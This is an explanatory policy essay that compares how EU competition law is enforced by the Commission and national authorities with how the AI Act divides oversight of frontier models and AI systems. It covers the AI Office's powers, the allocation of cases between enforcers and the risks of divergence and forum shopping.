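# Can national enforcers keep EU oversight of frontier AI models consistent?

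## How EU competition law came to have many enforcers

The European Union often passes a single law and leaves many bodies to enforce it. Competition law is a long-standing example. Article 101 of the EU's main treaty prohibits agreements between firms that restrict competition, such as price-fixing cartels, and Article 102 prohibits the abuse of a dominant market position. Since May 2004 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has enforced both articles alongside a competition authority in each member state. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, also divides enforcement. The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models and some systems built on them. National market surveillance authorities supervise most other AI systems and can order corrections, withdrawals and fines.

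If some thirty authorities enforce one law, a company that develops the most capable AI models could face different standards from different enforcers. Competition authorities have shared the enforcement of EU law for more than twenty years, so their experience is a useful precedent, though an imperfect one. They mostly judge commercial conduct after it has happened, while AI enforcers also have to check whether products meet technical requirements.

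### The terms

Divergence means that different authorities reach different outcomes on like facts under the same rule. Suppose Spanish officials order a hiring tool off the market, while Danish officials with the same test results leave it on sale. In the European Commission's *Summary report of NCA feedback* (2024), some national competition authorities (NCAs) point out that authorities may assess similar conduct slightly differently because their markets differ. That would not count as divergence, because the facts are not alike.

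Forum shopping is choosing where to locate, complain or apply to get a preferred enforcer. Capture occurs when an enforcer serves the interests of a firm, an industry or a government instead of the law's purpose, for instance by being lenient with a developer that employs thousands of people nearby. A gap is a case that no enforcer takes. For example, if a chatbot gives dangerous advice, the authority responsible for the app might blame the underlying model, while the authority responsible for the model blames the app.

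Fixing one of these problems can make another worse. A single central enforcer removes most divergence and prevents firms from seeking out a more lenient enforcer, but no other enforcer can step in if it is captured or overworked.

In the AI rules, a model is the trained component that produces text, images or decisions, and a system is the usable product that runs on one or more models. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that runs on OpenAI's GPT models. A provider develops a model or system and puts it on the market, and a deployer uses a system in its own work. A software company that sells a program for sorting job applications is a provider, and a supermarket chain that uses it to hire cashiers is a deployer.

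A general-purpose model can do many different tasks and be built into many products. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, roughly what the AI Act calls a general-purpose model with systemic risk. The flagship model behind a leading chatbot, which can debug code, summarise a lease and plan a holiday, is a frontier model, but a small model that only turns speech into text on a phone is not.

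### One enforcer, and a queue

Before 2004 the Commission controlled the most important decision in the system, which was whether to exempt a restrictive agreement under Article 101. The article's first paragraph prohibits agreements that may affect trade between member states and that restrict competition. Its third paragraph exempts agreements that improve production or distribution, or promote technical or economic progress, if consumers get a fair share of the benefit. The restrictions must also be indispensable and must not eliminate competition. A joint venture between two carmakers, for instance, limits their rivalry but may also give buyers a better car.

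Under Regulation 17 of 1962, only the Commission could grant that exemption. Firms that wanted it notified their agreements to the Commission and waited for a decision. National authorities had to stop work on a case once the Commission opened its own proceedings.

McIntyre (2023), in *Decentralisation and Recentralisation*, explains why this concentration of power made sense at the time. The treaty does not define "restriction of competition", "abuse" or "dominant position". Dozens of authorities and courts would have interpreted these terms differently, whereas a single enforcer could work out their meaning case by case and revise it without creating different national versions of the law. Many governments also preferred industrial policy, the support of favoured domestic industries, to strict competition. Much later, the Commission made a similar argument when it cited a "risk of divergence"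 as a reason to enforce from Brussels the Digital Markets Act, a set of rules for the largest online platforms.

The exemption also involved more policy than its wording suggests. McIntyre recounts that after a 1977 judgment of the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, the Commission took sport, industrial policy and environmental protection into account when granting exemptions. Sharing the exemption power with national authorities therefore meant sharing a good deal of judgement about what competition law is for.

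Regulation 17 gave the Commission more cases than it could decide. The Court read the prohibition very widely, so it could cover an agreement between firms from a single member state, or one that the parties had not yet carried out. The wider the prohibition, the more agreements needed an exemption, and only the Commission could grant one. By 1967 it had a backlog of some 37,000 files. The *Support Study for the Evaluation of Regulations 1/2003 and 773/2004* (Steppe, Devroe and colleagues, 2024), which the Commission paid for, found only 642 decisions of every kind under Regulation 17, including exemptions and rejected complaints, over about forty years, or roughly sixteen a year.

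To cope, officials exempted whole categories of agreement by regulation and closed most of the remaining files with "comfort letters", informal notices that the Commission saw no reason to act. A comfort letter did not bind a national court, so a firm could wait years and still not get a definite answer.

The most important cases were also missing from the queue of notified agreements. National authorities told the European Commission that very few of these agreements had raised competition concerns. Members of secret cartels do not notify their agreements, so the Commission was spending staff time on agreements that firms were willing to show it.

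### The 1999 White Paper and the switch to direct application

In April 1999 the Commission published a White Paper, a formal policy proposal, in which it proposed to give up its monopoly on granting exemptions and to end notification. The exemption would apply directly, so an agreement that met the conditions of Article 101(3) would be lawful from the day the parties signed it, without a prior decision. Any competition authority or court could later decide whether the agreement met those conditions. This would free the Commission's staff to pursue cartels and other serious cases.

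Enlargement made the case for reform more urgent. The Commission already could not clear its backlog with fifteen member states, and ten more countries were preparing to join. Without reform, the backlog would have grown.

The objections at the time were mostly about consistency. According to Brook and Rodger's *Decentralised judicial review of EU competition law enforcement*, the Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body, did not trust national courts to rule consistently without help. It wanted a supranational court to hear appeals from national judgments on the authorities' decisions, on both facts and law. Other critics told the Commission that divergent rulings by national courts would threaten the single market.

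The member states did not create that court. National judges can, and sometimes must, ask the Court of Justice how to interpret EU law, but the Court answers only the question of law and leaves them to decide the case. This ties national courts to the Court of Justice much more weakly than an appeal would, because it depends on a national judge deciding to ask.

The Council adopted Regulation 1/2003 in December 2002, and it applied from 1 May 2004, the day ten new members joined the EU. Firms had already begun to adjust, and new notifications fell by about a quarter in 2003, according to the European Commission's *XXXIIIrd Report on Competition Policy* (2004).

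Before the change, a company could ask the Commission about a doubtful distribution contract. Afterwards it had to assess the contract itself, usually with expensive lawyers, and accept that an authority in any affected country might take a different view years later. Companies could act faster, but they lost whatever certainty an exemption had offered. In its 2024 evaluation, summarised in IEU Monitoring (2024), the Commission judges the change a success. It reports cost savings for itself and for business, and says firms adapted well, though they still want guidance.

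### What Regulation 1/2003 handed over

Three articles contain most of the transfer.

Article 3 settles which law applies. When a national authority or court applies its own competition law to an agreement that may affect trade between member states, it must apply Article 101 as well. It must also apply Article 102 when it applies national law to an abuse that Article 102 prohibits. National law may not forbid an agreement that EU law allows, although it may be stricter about what a firm does on its own. Without Article 3, an authority that disliked the EU rule could have applied only national law.

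Under Article 5, national authorities can order a firm to end an infringement, impose interim measures, accept binding commitments, and impose fines or other penalties available under national law. If, based on the information they hold, the conditions for a prohibition are not met, they may decide that there are "no grounds for action on their part".

Article 6 lets national courts apply Articles 101 and 102 in full, including the exemption. If a competitor sues a firm over a contract, the firm can therefore defend the contract on its merits without waiting for a Commission decision.

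The regulation barely changed procedure. National authorities received the same substantive rules, but their powers to search premises, question people and impose fines still came from national law, as the European Commission acknowledges in its *Report from the Commission to the Council and the European Parliament* (2024). Two authorities could agree on what Article 101 means and still reach different results because only one of them could obtain the evidence. The EU did not set minimum powers until a 2018 directive.

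Van Cleynenbreugel (2016), in *Sharing Powers Within Exclusive Competences*, describes the traditional legal view that competition rules for the internal market belong to the EU alone, so national authorities enforce them as its agents, on terms that the EU sets and can withdraw. He finds that court rulings only partly fit this view. Judges have left the member states almost no room beyond what the regulation grants when ruling on whether an authority has a power. But in cases about how national bodies use their powers, they have treated enforcement more like a responsibility shared by the EU and the member states.

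### What the Commission kept

The Commission can still investigate and punish infringements anywhere in the Union. If it opens a case itself, the national authorities lose competence over that case. When the EU's public interest requires it, the Commission can also declare under Article 10 that Article 101 or 102 does not apply to particular conduct. The regulation's preamble reserves such declarations for exceptional cases, mainly new kinds of practice without settled law.

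It was unclear whether national authorities could issue similar declarations until a Polish telecoms dispute reached the EU Court of Justice. The head of the Polish competition authority had investigated Telekomunikacja Polska, a dominant operator, and found no abuse. He issued a decision under Polish law that the company had not engaged in a restrictive practice. Under EU law, he only closed the proceedings as having no purpose, because he believed he had no power to do more. A competitor, Tele2 Polska, challenged the decision. Two lower courts agreed with Tele2, holding that because the authority had cleared the company under Polish law, it should have made the same finding under EU law.

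The authority argued before Poland's Supreme Court that Article 5 lists four kinds of substantive decision, and that a finding of no infringement is not one of them. It explained the omission by citing *ne bis in idem*, the principle that nobody should face proceedings twice for the same conduct. Under that principle, a national clearance might stop the Commission from ever pursuing the firm. The Supreme Court saw some merit in the opposite reading. If an authority may decide that there are no grounds for action, perhaps it may also give binding reasons for that decision.

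The Court of Justice agreed with the authority in its *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber) of 3 May 2011* (2011), usually called *Tele2 Polska*. A national authority that finds no abuse may close the case, but only the Commission may find that no breach of Article 102 took place. A national finding of no breach "might prevent the Commission from finding subsequently" that the practice was unlawful, and so put the uniform application of Article 102 at risk. The Court also set aside any national rule that would force an authority to end such a case with a finding of no breach.

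By design, any national authority can find that conduct breaks EU competition law, but none can rule that it complies. This protects against forum shopping, because a firm gains little from persuading one friendly authority that its conduct is harmless. That authority can drop the case, but its decision does not bind the Commission or other national authorities. The rule does not address the opposite risk, that one authority condemns conduct another would have tolerated.

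It also disadvantages firms that have done nothing wrong. After an investigation that may have lasted years, the most a national authority can give them is a statement that it will not act. The Commission's own power to issue clearances was meant to fill that gap, but as Chilling Competition's *The Perverse Effects of the Court’s Ruling in Tele2 Polska* (2011) noted a few weeks after the judgment, the Commission had never used it. It still had not done so by the end of 2022, when all 215 substantive Commission decisions that Steppe and colleagues had found either prohibited conduct or made commitments binding.

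### The output since 2004

Between May 2004 and August 2024, the Commission adopted 225 enforcement decisions under the new system. It also imposed more than €42 billion in fines, of which about €37 billion has survived in the EU courts. The announcement reproduced by IEU Monitoring gives no end date for the fines, but the questions and answers published with it give the end of 2022, so the two totals probably cover slightly different periods.

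The national authorities have issued far more decisions. Steppe and colleagues collected decisions up to December 2022, including those of the United Kingdom's authorities until January 2020.

| Decisions applying Article 101 or 102 | Commission | National and UK authorities |
|---|---|---|
| All, May 2004 to December 2022 | 215 | 1,470 |
| Prohibitions | 163 | 1,013 |
| Binding commitments | 52 | 356 |
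| Under Article 101 only | 169 | 975 |
| Under Article 102 only | 44 | 400 |
| Under both articles | 2 | 95 |
| Prohibitions, 2007 to 2022 | 127 | 931 |

The national total also includes 51 interim measures, 48 decisions of mixed type and two that the researchers could not classify. The Commission's total of 215 excludes its only interim measure of the period, against the chipmaker Broadcom in 2019. These differences are small, and national authorities produced more than 85% of the decisions under either way of counting.

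The growth in prohibition decisions came from national authorities. The Commission adopted 121 in the last sixteen years of Regulation 17, from 1988 to 2003, and 127 in the sixteen years from 2007 to 2022. It is harder to say how much of the national growth was new enforcement, since many authorities had already pursued the same kinds of conduct under national law, and Article 3 obliged them to apply EU law to such cases from 2004. Some of the 931 national prohibitions must therefore be in cases that authorities would previously have decided under national law.

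The source of cases in Brussels did change. Of the 215 decisions, 94 began on the Commission's own initiative and 91 with a leniency application, in which a cartel member confesses in return for immunity or a lower fine. Only 30 began with a formal complaint. Cartels account for 112 of the 169 decisions under Article 101. This caseload is much closer to the White Paper's aim than a queue of voluntary notifications.

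The work is slow, though. In cases where Steppe and colleagues could establish a starting date, the Commission took four and a half years on average to reach a decision, and about half of the prohibition decisions that followed a formal complaint took more than seven years. Information technology, internet services and consumer electronics together account for 28 Commission decisions, the second-largest group after basic and manufacturing industries.

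### Why the totals say little about consistency

A large number of decisions shows that the authorities are active, but not how much they agree. Testing for divergence requires comparing how different authorities treated similar conduct.

The inventories also leave out most cases in which an authority took no action. Steppe and colleagues counted prohibitions, commitments and interim measures, but not cases closed for lack of grounds. Since *Tele2 Polska*, national authorities have had to close every case without an infringement this way. An authority that routinely tolerates a practice its neighbours punish will therefore appear in these statistics only as one that made few decisions.

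Another difficulty is that national authorities often enforce only their own competition law. Among 2,707 prohibition and commitment decisions by the authorities of the present member states, 1,368 applied national law alone, 1,140 applied both EU and national law, and 191 applied EU law alone. The researchers could not tell which law applied in the other eight. Some cases may fall outside EU law because they do not affect trade between member states, such as a cartel of driving schools in one town. But an authority might also prefer familiar domestic law and define a case's effects narrowly enough to stay within it. National authorities have complained to the European Commission that the regulation does not define the effect-on-trade test in more detail. Nobody can tell which explanation applies to a case without reading its file.

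The figures also depend on how cases are counted. Steppe and colleagues treated German fining decisions and Irish criminal convictions as orders to end an infringement, which is reasonable but groups quite different proceedings together. National authorities could check the data but did not guarantee it. The European Commission's 2014 ten-year review used draft decisions that national authorities had sent to it, some of which may have changed or never been issued. The two series are therefore not comparable enough to join into one trend.

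Survey evidence is also inconclusive. Of the 223 lawyers who told Steppe and colleagues how well the system applies the law uniformly, coherently and effectively, three quarters were positive. Among attorneys in private practice, 8 of 175 were negative, compared with 11 of 48 in-house counsel. The sample is small, the question combines uniformity with effectiveness, and the Commission approved the list of people to interview. The gap still deserves some weight, because in-house counsel at a company operating in twenty countries are well placed to notice when it gets different answers.

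The Commission knows least about what happens in national courts. National judges review the decisions of national authorities and can overturn one that every authority in Europe would have endorsed. Brook and Rodger collected 5,707 judgments in such appeals, issued between May 2004 and April 2021 in the 27 member states and the United Kingdom. Member states must send the Commission every written judgment that applies Article 101 or 102, but by the end of 2022 it had received only about 1,600, including those from private lawsuits.

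The comparison somewhat overstates the shortfall, because the database also covers appeals decided purely under national law, which no state had to send. Such appeals are common. In several countries that joined the EU in 2004 or later, including Poland, Lithuania and Bulgaria, more than 70% of first-instance judgments concerned national law alone. Even so, the Commission clearly lacks complete information on how national courts apply the rules.

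Brook and Rodger suspect the cause is a lack of national rules. An EU regulation applies directly, without national legislation to put it into effect, so many member states never wrote rules on when and how a court should send its judgments to Brussels, or on how to reconcile this with privacy law. The AI Act is also a regulation, and someone at national level will need clear instructions to carry out any duty it contains to pass information to Brussels.

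## How oversight of frontier AI is divided between Brussels and the member states

Unlike in competition law, national authorities cannot check whether the developer of a frontier model has met its legal duties under the AI Act. Article 88 gives the Commission "exclusive powers to supervise and enforce Chapter V" (activeMind.legal, *Article 88*), the chapter that contains the duties on general-purpose models. If Danish officials suspect that a developer skipped a safety test, they can ask the Commission to act, but they cannot open a case themselves.

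The Commission must entrust this work to its AI Office, which is not an independent agency. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, includes a definition that treats every reference to the office as a reference to the Commission. Developers must therefore challenge the office's decisions in the EU courts in Luxembourg, while firms contest national authorities' fines in national courts.

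National authorities become involved when somebody turns a model into a product. Most of the division of oversight between Brussels and the member states concerns those products.

### The duties on models and the Commission's powers

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, lists the duties of general-purpose model providers in a guide on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Every provider must keep technical documentation, give information to the companies that build on its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of free and open-source models need only adopt the copyright policy and publish the summary, unless the model poses systemic risk.

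Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. The law presumes that a model has the high-impact capabilities that define this category once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic calculations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that threshold or of learning that it will. The risks include chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

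These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

The Commission's powers become more intrusive in steps:

- Under Article 91 it can demand documents and information.
- Under Article 92 it can evaluate a model if the documents do not settle whether the provider complies, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk.
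- Under Article 93 it can require the provider to comply, to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
- Under Article 101 it can fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with €20 billion in yearly sales, the ceiling is €600 million.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted two weeks before enforcement began, sets the rules for an evaluation. Evaluators may ask for access to the source code, the servers that host the model and the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training). Their access may extend to "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider". The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging so that it cannot see what the evaluators are testing.

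In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market as an interim measure before it opens formal proceedings. It must first find an apparent infringement and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the law protects. Regulation 1/2003 contains a similar power, but there the damage must be irreparable as well as serious.

The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes "technical compliance dialogues" with developers as the AI Office's first tool of choice and says this did not change in August 2026. The Office reserves its formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. Most of the developers concerned have also signed a voluntary code of practice, and the Commission has said it will focus on whether signatories follow the code. A developer that cooperates may therefore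 never receive a formal decision, which will make it hard for outsiders to assess how it was treated.

### Systems that only the AI Office supervises

The AI Office also supervises some products built on models. The original act of 2024 already gave it the powers of a market surveillance authority where one provider made both the model and the system. CMS's *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU* quotes the preamble on this point and concludes that the AI Office should in principle supervise AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf) if they come from the model's own provider.

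The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act to widen the AI Office's enforcement role and make it exclusive. Under the new Article 75(1), the AI Office alone enforces the act for same-group systems and platform systems.

A same-group system runs on a general-purpose model developed by the same provider or by another provider in the same undertaking. ChatGPT is a simple example, because OpenAI makes both the chatbot and its models. The term "undertaking" comes from competition law and means an economic unit, however many companies it contains. A developer therefore cannot avoid the AI Office's supervision by putting its model in one subsidiary and its chatbot in another.

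A platform system is, or forms part of, a very large online platform or search engine. The Commission designates these services under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, generally once they reach 45 million monthly users in the EU. A system can qualify regardless of who made its underlying model, and even if it doesn't use a general-purpose model, as with a small program that only ranks videos.

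Four kinds of same-group system stay with national authorities:

- systems related to products under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I of the act, such as medical devices and lifts
- systems for critical infrastructure, for instance a safety component in an electricity network
- systems provided by law enforcement authorities, border authorities and financial institutions, within limits set by Article 74(6)
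- systems for the administration of justice, such as a tool that helps judges to research the law.

The exception for police, border authorities and banks covers only systems that these bodies provide. If an AI company builds a border-screening tool on its own model and sells it to a government, the company is the provider, so the AI Office supervises it. The exception matters only where a bank or a public authority, or its group, has developed both the model and the system, which is rare for frontier models.

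The drafting is also awkward. Article 74(6), in the European Commission's *Article 74*, covers only financial institutions, while Article 74(8) covers law enforcement and border management. The limit probably applies only to financial institutions, since otherwise the exception would never cover the police or border authorities it names.

None of the four exceptions applies to platform systems. Suppose a bank offers a credit-scoring tool on its own website and also builds it into a very large online marketplace. As Article 75(1) is worded, a national financial supervisor would oversee the tool on the website, and the AI Office would oversee it on the marketplace.

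### Outside deployers and other national responsibilities

The AI Office has exclusive competence over providers of these systems, but over deployers only if they are also the provider or belong to the same undertaking. National authorities still supervise a hospital, town hall or supermarket that uses an AI company's chatbot, even though the AI Office supervises the company.

The European Parliament and Council give no separate reason for this in the amendment's preamble. One plausible reason is that the facts about how a developer built and tested a chatbot are the same across the EU, so one authority can assess them for every member state. Checking whether a Portuguese hospital gave its staff proper instructions, however, requires local evidence, with witnesses and records in Portuguese. There are also far more deployers than developers, and an office in Brussels could not inspect many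 deployers.

Two authorities can oversee the same product. Suppose an AI company sells a recruitment tool built on its own model, and an employer uses it to reject qualified older applicants. The AI Office can examine whether the company tested the tool for bias, while the employer's national authority can examine whether the employer followed the company's instructions and had someone check the results.

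The same rule can divide responsibility for a platform between the AI Office and a national authority. If a social network builds an assistant on another company's model and offers it under its own name, the network is the provider, and the AI Office supervises it. If the network uses a finished system from an unrelated company, the AI Office supervises the seller, and a national authority oversees the network's duties as a deployer.

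National authorities also supervise systems whose provider is unrelated to the model's developer, and systems that use no general-purpose model, unless they are part of a very large platform or search engine. This covers most commercial software that uses AI. For systems used by the EU's own institutions, the European Data Protection Supervisor, an EU body, is the supervisor instead.

National authorities have considerable powers over high-risk systems. The act classifies a system as high-risk if it serves a sensitive purpose listed in the act, such as recruitment or credit scoring, or is a safety component in certain regulated products. Under Article 74, providers of these systems must give the authorities full access to their documentation and to the data they used for training and testing. Authorities can also see the source code if they need it to judge compliance and other tests have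 proved insufficient.

However, the provider of a system may know little about the model it bought. If a national authority cannot finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the model, it can ask the AI Office for help. Under the European Commission's *Article 75*, the office must then provide the information it considers relevant within 30 days of the request.

### One model in five settings

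Suppose an AI company releases a frontier model in September 2026 and offers it in its own chatbot. A social network with 100 million European users builds an assistant on the same model. An unrelated software firm uses it in a tool that ranks job applicants. A bank builds a system on it to score loan applications, and a national border authority builds one to assess the risk posed by travellers. The table covers these five systems and the model itself.

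| Setting | Who enforces | Legal ground | When the main duties apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | AI Office | Article 88 | Since 2 August 2025, enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| The developer's own chatbot | AI Office | Article 75(1)(a): same provider | Transparency rules since 2 August 2026 |
| The social network's assistant | AI Office | Article 75(1)(b): part of a very large platform | Transparency rules since 2 August 2026 |
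| The software firm's hiring tool | National market surveillance authority | Outside Article 75(1), so the national rules of Article 74 apply | High-risk duties from 2 December 2027 |
| The bank's credit scoring | National financial supervisor, unless the state chooses another authority | Article 74(6) | High-risk duties from 2 December 2027 |
| The border authority's risk tool | National data protection authority, or another body that meets the same legal conditions | Article 74(8) | High-risk duties from 2 December 2027 |

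The bank and the border authority each built their system on another company's model. Because the model and the system do not come from the same group, neither needs the exceptions in Article 75(1).

The last column leaves out rules that already apply to everyone. Providers and deployers have had to avoid the act's prohibited practices, such as harmful manipulation, since February 2025, and national authorities have been able to enforce those prohibitions against the hiring firm, the bank and the border authority since 2 August 2026. The 2026 amendment adds a ban, effective 2 December 2026, on systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. National authorities cannot yet demand the risk management and record-keeping that the law will require of high-risk systems.

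When the high-risk duties take effect in December 2027, systems already on the market will be exempt until their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must generally comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes, so an unchanged border tool from 2026 could run for almost four years before the duties apply.

A small change in a product's use or ownership can move it to a different enforcer. If the bank used its system to rank job applicants, an ordinary market surveillance authority would replace the financial supervisor, because the system would no longer be connected with financial services. If the model's developer bought the software firm, supervision of the hiring tool's provider would move to Brussels, although employers would notice no difference in the product.

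If the hiring tool discriminates because of a flaw in the model, the national authority can order the software firm to fix or withdraw the tool, but only the AI Office can enforce the model duties against the developer. National authorities therefore cannot reach different conclusions about whether the developer has met those duties, though they can still do so about the hiring tool.

### Why the EU moved more supervision to Brussels

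The Commission proposed the amendment in November 2025, when the act's high-risk rules were still due to apply from August 2026. Marcelin (2026), in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a research note for the European Parliament, describes the regime then in place as a hybrid, with enforcement central for models and mostly national for systems. He adds that researchers saw the national part as dominant and feared uneven enforcement. Parliament adopted the final text on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The amendment entered into force on 27 July.

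The European Parliament and Council cite coherence, clarity and effectiveness, along with the systems' reach and impact, as reasons for the AI Office to supervise AI systems built on a model from the same corporate group. The argument is strong for a frontier developer's chatbot, because much of the chatbot's behaviour comes from the model, which the AI Office already supervises. National authorities would have to repeat much of the same testing, and could then give the developer conflicting orders about a product that is identical in every country.

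The Commission can now supervise a platform, the AI system inside it and the general-purpose model underlying that system. The lawmakers justify this by citing the Commission's existing role under the Digital Services Act, the reach of very large platforms and their potential to cause "complex and large societal harms".

The preamble partly undermines this second argument. Officials may use information obtained under the Digital Services Act to enforce the AI Act, or the reverse, only if the company agrees. In January 2026, the Commission opened an investigation of the social network X over sexual images made with its AI tool Grok, as reported in Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Because that investigation is under the Digital Services Act, the Commission might have to collect some of the same evidence again to pursue Grok under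 the AI Act, even though it enforces both laws.

Centralisation also depends on whether the AI Office can do the extra work. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report that found the office's projected staff and budget inadequate.

### How the new powers compare with Regulation 1/2003

The amendment added Articles 75a to 75c, which govern how the AI Office investigates and punishes the providers of same-group and platform systems, along with their in-house deployers. Much of the wording closely resembles competition law. During the negotiations, Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers* reported that the member states were giving the office inspection powers comparable to those of competition officials, and had dropped a duty to open proceedings whenever the office had a reasonable suspicion. Under the final text,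 the office can choose whether to open an investigation, much as the Commission can in competition cases.

The similarity is clearest for inspections. Article 20 of Regulation 1/2003 (consolidated text, EUR-Lex, 2009) lets Commission officials enter premises, examine and copy records, question staff and seal rooms. Article 75a gives the AI Office the same five powers in nearly the same words, and adds "data" to the records that officials may examine. Under both laws, national authorities must help if a company resists, with the police if necessary.

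The AI Office can enter only business premises, land and property in the EU, while competition officials can also search vehicles and, with a judge's permission, the homes of directors and staff. The restriction to the EU limits the AI Office's inspections because many frontier developers keep their research teams in the United States, although the amendment also allows remote inspections.

National courts have almost the same role under Article 75a as under Article 20. If national law requires a judge's permission for an inspection, the judge may check only that the measures are neither arbitrary nor excessive, and may ask why officials suspect an infringement. The judge may not question whether the inspection is necessary or demand the case file, and only the EU courts can review whether the decision is lawful. Article 75a omits Article 20's requirement that the judge check that the Commission's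 decision is authentic, and it requires the judge to act promptly. A company in Warsaw and one in Lisbon should therefore get much the same judicial protection under the rules, though practice may differ.

The rules on inspections by national authorities resemble those in EU competition law, but their wording is weaker. Under Article 22(2) of Regulation 1/2003, national competition authorities "shall undertake" inspections at the Commission's request, whereas Article 75a(5) provides that a market surveillance authority "may" carry out an inspection for the AI Office. This is closer to Article 22(1) of the Regulation, which lets national competition authorities inspect on each other's behalf. Another part of the amendment obliges national authorities to give the office the assistance it needs, including with inspections. An authority therefore probably could not refuse all help, but it has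 more room than a competition authority to argue that it need not carry out a particular inspection itself.

The amendment's rules on commitments follow Article 9 of Regulation 1/2003. A company under investigation can offer to change its conduct, and the authority can make that promise binding and end the case. Under both laws, the authority can reopen the case if the facts have materially changed, the company has broken its promise, or the company supplied incomplete, incorrect or misleading information.

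Before the Commission accepts commitments in a competition case, it must publish a summary and give outsiders at least a month to comment. Article 75b of the AI rules does not require this consultation, and the AI Office has to publish only its final decision. Rival developers and the people affected by a system, who are often the ones who can tell whether a promised fix will work, might first hear of a settlement once it is binding.

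Daily penalties put pressure on a company that ignores an order. In competition law, Article 24 of Regulation 1/2003 caps them at 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay. Article 75c is less clear, because it sets the cap at 5% of "the average daily income or worldwide annual turnover". For a company with €36.5 billion in annual turnover, the cap would be €5 million a day if based on average daily turnover, but more than €1.8 billion a day if based on annual turnover. Lawmakers surely meant the lower figure, since they also require the penalties to be proportionate.

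Some of the new powers have no close counterpart in Regulation 1/2003. The AI Office can order a company to give it access to an AI system and explain it, and to keep documents that may become evidence. It is also responsible for checks on certain high-risk systems before they reach the market. Specialised testing bodies will carry out these checks at the provider's expense. Among systems for the sensitive uses listed in the act, only biometric ones, such as those that identify people by their faces, currently need them. The checks cover far fewer cases than the system of prior approval for agreements, which the EU abolished in 2004.

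The inspection and daily-penalty powers in Articles 75a and 75c apply only to AI systems. The act's separate rules for enforcing the duties on models provide for information requests, evaluations, corrective measures and fines. Officials can therefore enter a developer's Dublin office to investigate its chatbot, but to investigate the model they have to rely on documents and technical access. The difference may be smaller in practice, because the AI Office can use information from a system investigation for any purpose of the AI Act, which seems to include enforcing the duties on models. Competition officials, by contrast, may use information only for the purpose for which they collected it.

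## Who takes a case, and whether firms can choose their enforcer

When 27 countries enforce one law, they need a rule for which of them handles a company that sells in all 27. That rule also determines what a company would have to change to get a different enforcer. In competition law, the enforcer depends mainly on where the conduct affects the market. In data protection, it depends on where the company runs its European business, which is easier to change than where its customers are. Under the AI Act, it depends on where the system is on sale or in use, except for systems that the AI Office supervises.

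### Competition law follows the effects

The European Commission's *Commission Notice on cooperation within the Network of Competition Authorities* (2004), usually called the Network Notice, starts from the position that every authority may apply EU competition law and may decide for itself whether to investigate. An authority is "well placed" to take a case if it meets all of these conditions:

- The conduct has substantial effects on competition in its territory, or firms carry it out there, or it originates there.
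- The authority can end the whole infringement and, where appropriate, punish it adequately.
- It can gather the evidence, with help from other authorities if necessary.

If firms fix prices mainly in one country, that country's authority takes the case. If a Belgian and a Dutch firm agree to stay out of each other's home markets, both authorities may need to act, because neither can punish the whole agreement alone. The Commission is "particularly well placed" to act when conduct affects competition in more than three member states. It is also well placed if a case raises a new issue or is closely linked to EU rules that only the Commission can apply.

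These are guidelines for dividing work, and they do not take away anyone's jurisdiction. An authority must tell the Commission about a case before or just after its first formal investigative step. If another authority wants the case, the authorities normally have two months to agree on who keeps it. After that, the case stays where it is unless the known facts change materially. Usually, the authority that received the complaint or opened the investigation continues to handle the case.

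A company can do little to influence which authority takes its case. If it moves its headquarters from Paris to Dublin, the French authority can still act because the company's French customers remain in France. The move might even add an enforcer, since the Irish authority could argue that the conduct originates in Ireland. A friendly authority is also little help because, under *Tele2 Polska*, it cannot declare the company's conduct lawful.

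Amazon tried and failed to have a single enforcer handle its case. In November 2020 the Commission opened an investigation into whether Amazon favoured its own offers, and those of sellers using its delivery service, in the "Buy Box" on its product pages. It covered the whole European Economic Area (the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein) except Italy, where the national authority was already investigating similar conduct. Amazon asked the EU courts to annul the exclusion. As Stibbe's *ECJ accepts carve-out Italy in Commission’s Amazon Buy Box investigation* explains, the Court of Justice ruled in April 2023 that a company has no right to have the Commission handle its entire case. An Italian court later confirmed the Italian authority's jurisdiction, according to the law firm Bird & Bird.

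Complainants have more choice than the companies they complain about. A software firm that loses customers in four countries to a dominant rival can complain to whichever of the four authorities it thinks is most likely to act. It can also go to the Commission, which must issue a formal decision if it rejects the complaint. The complainant's rights at a national authority depend on national law. An authority may, but need not, reject a complaint because another authority is handling the case or has already handled it. A second authority may therefore investigate a case that the first dropped for lack of evidence.

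This sort of forum shopping can help a complainant get round an authority that is slow or unwilling. Martijn Snoep, chairman of the Dutch competition authority, writes in *From coordination to cooperation, a step change in EU competition law enforcement* that national authorities now have the experience and confidence to take on more complicated cross-border cases, which gives complainants more options. He says that sharing out cases has generally worked well. But he worries about cases that affect only a few member states, because the Commission is likely to give them low priority and parallel national investigations can end in different outcomes.

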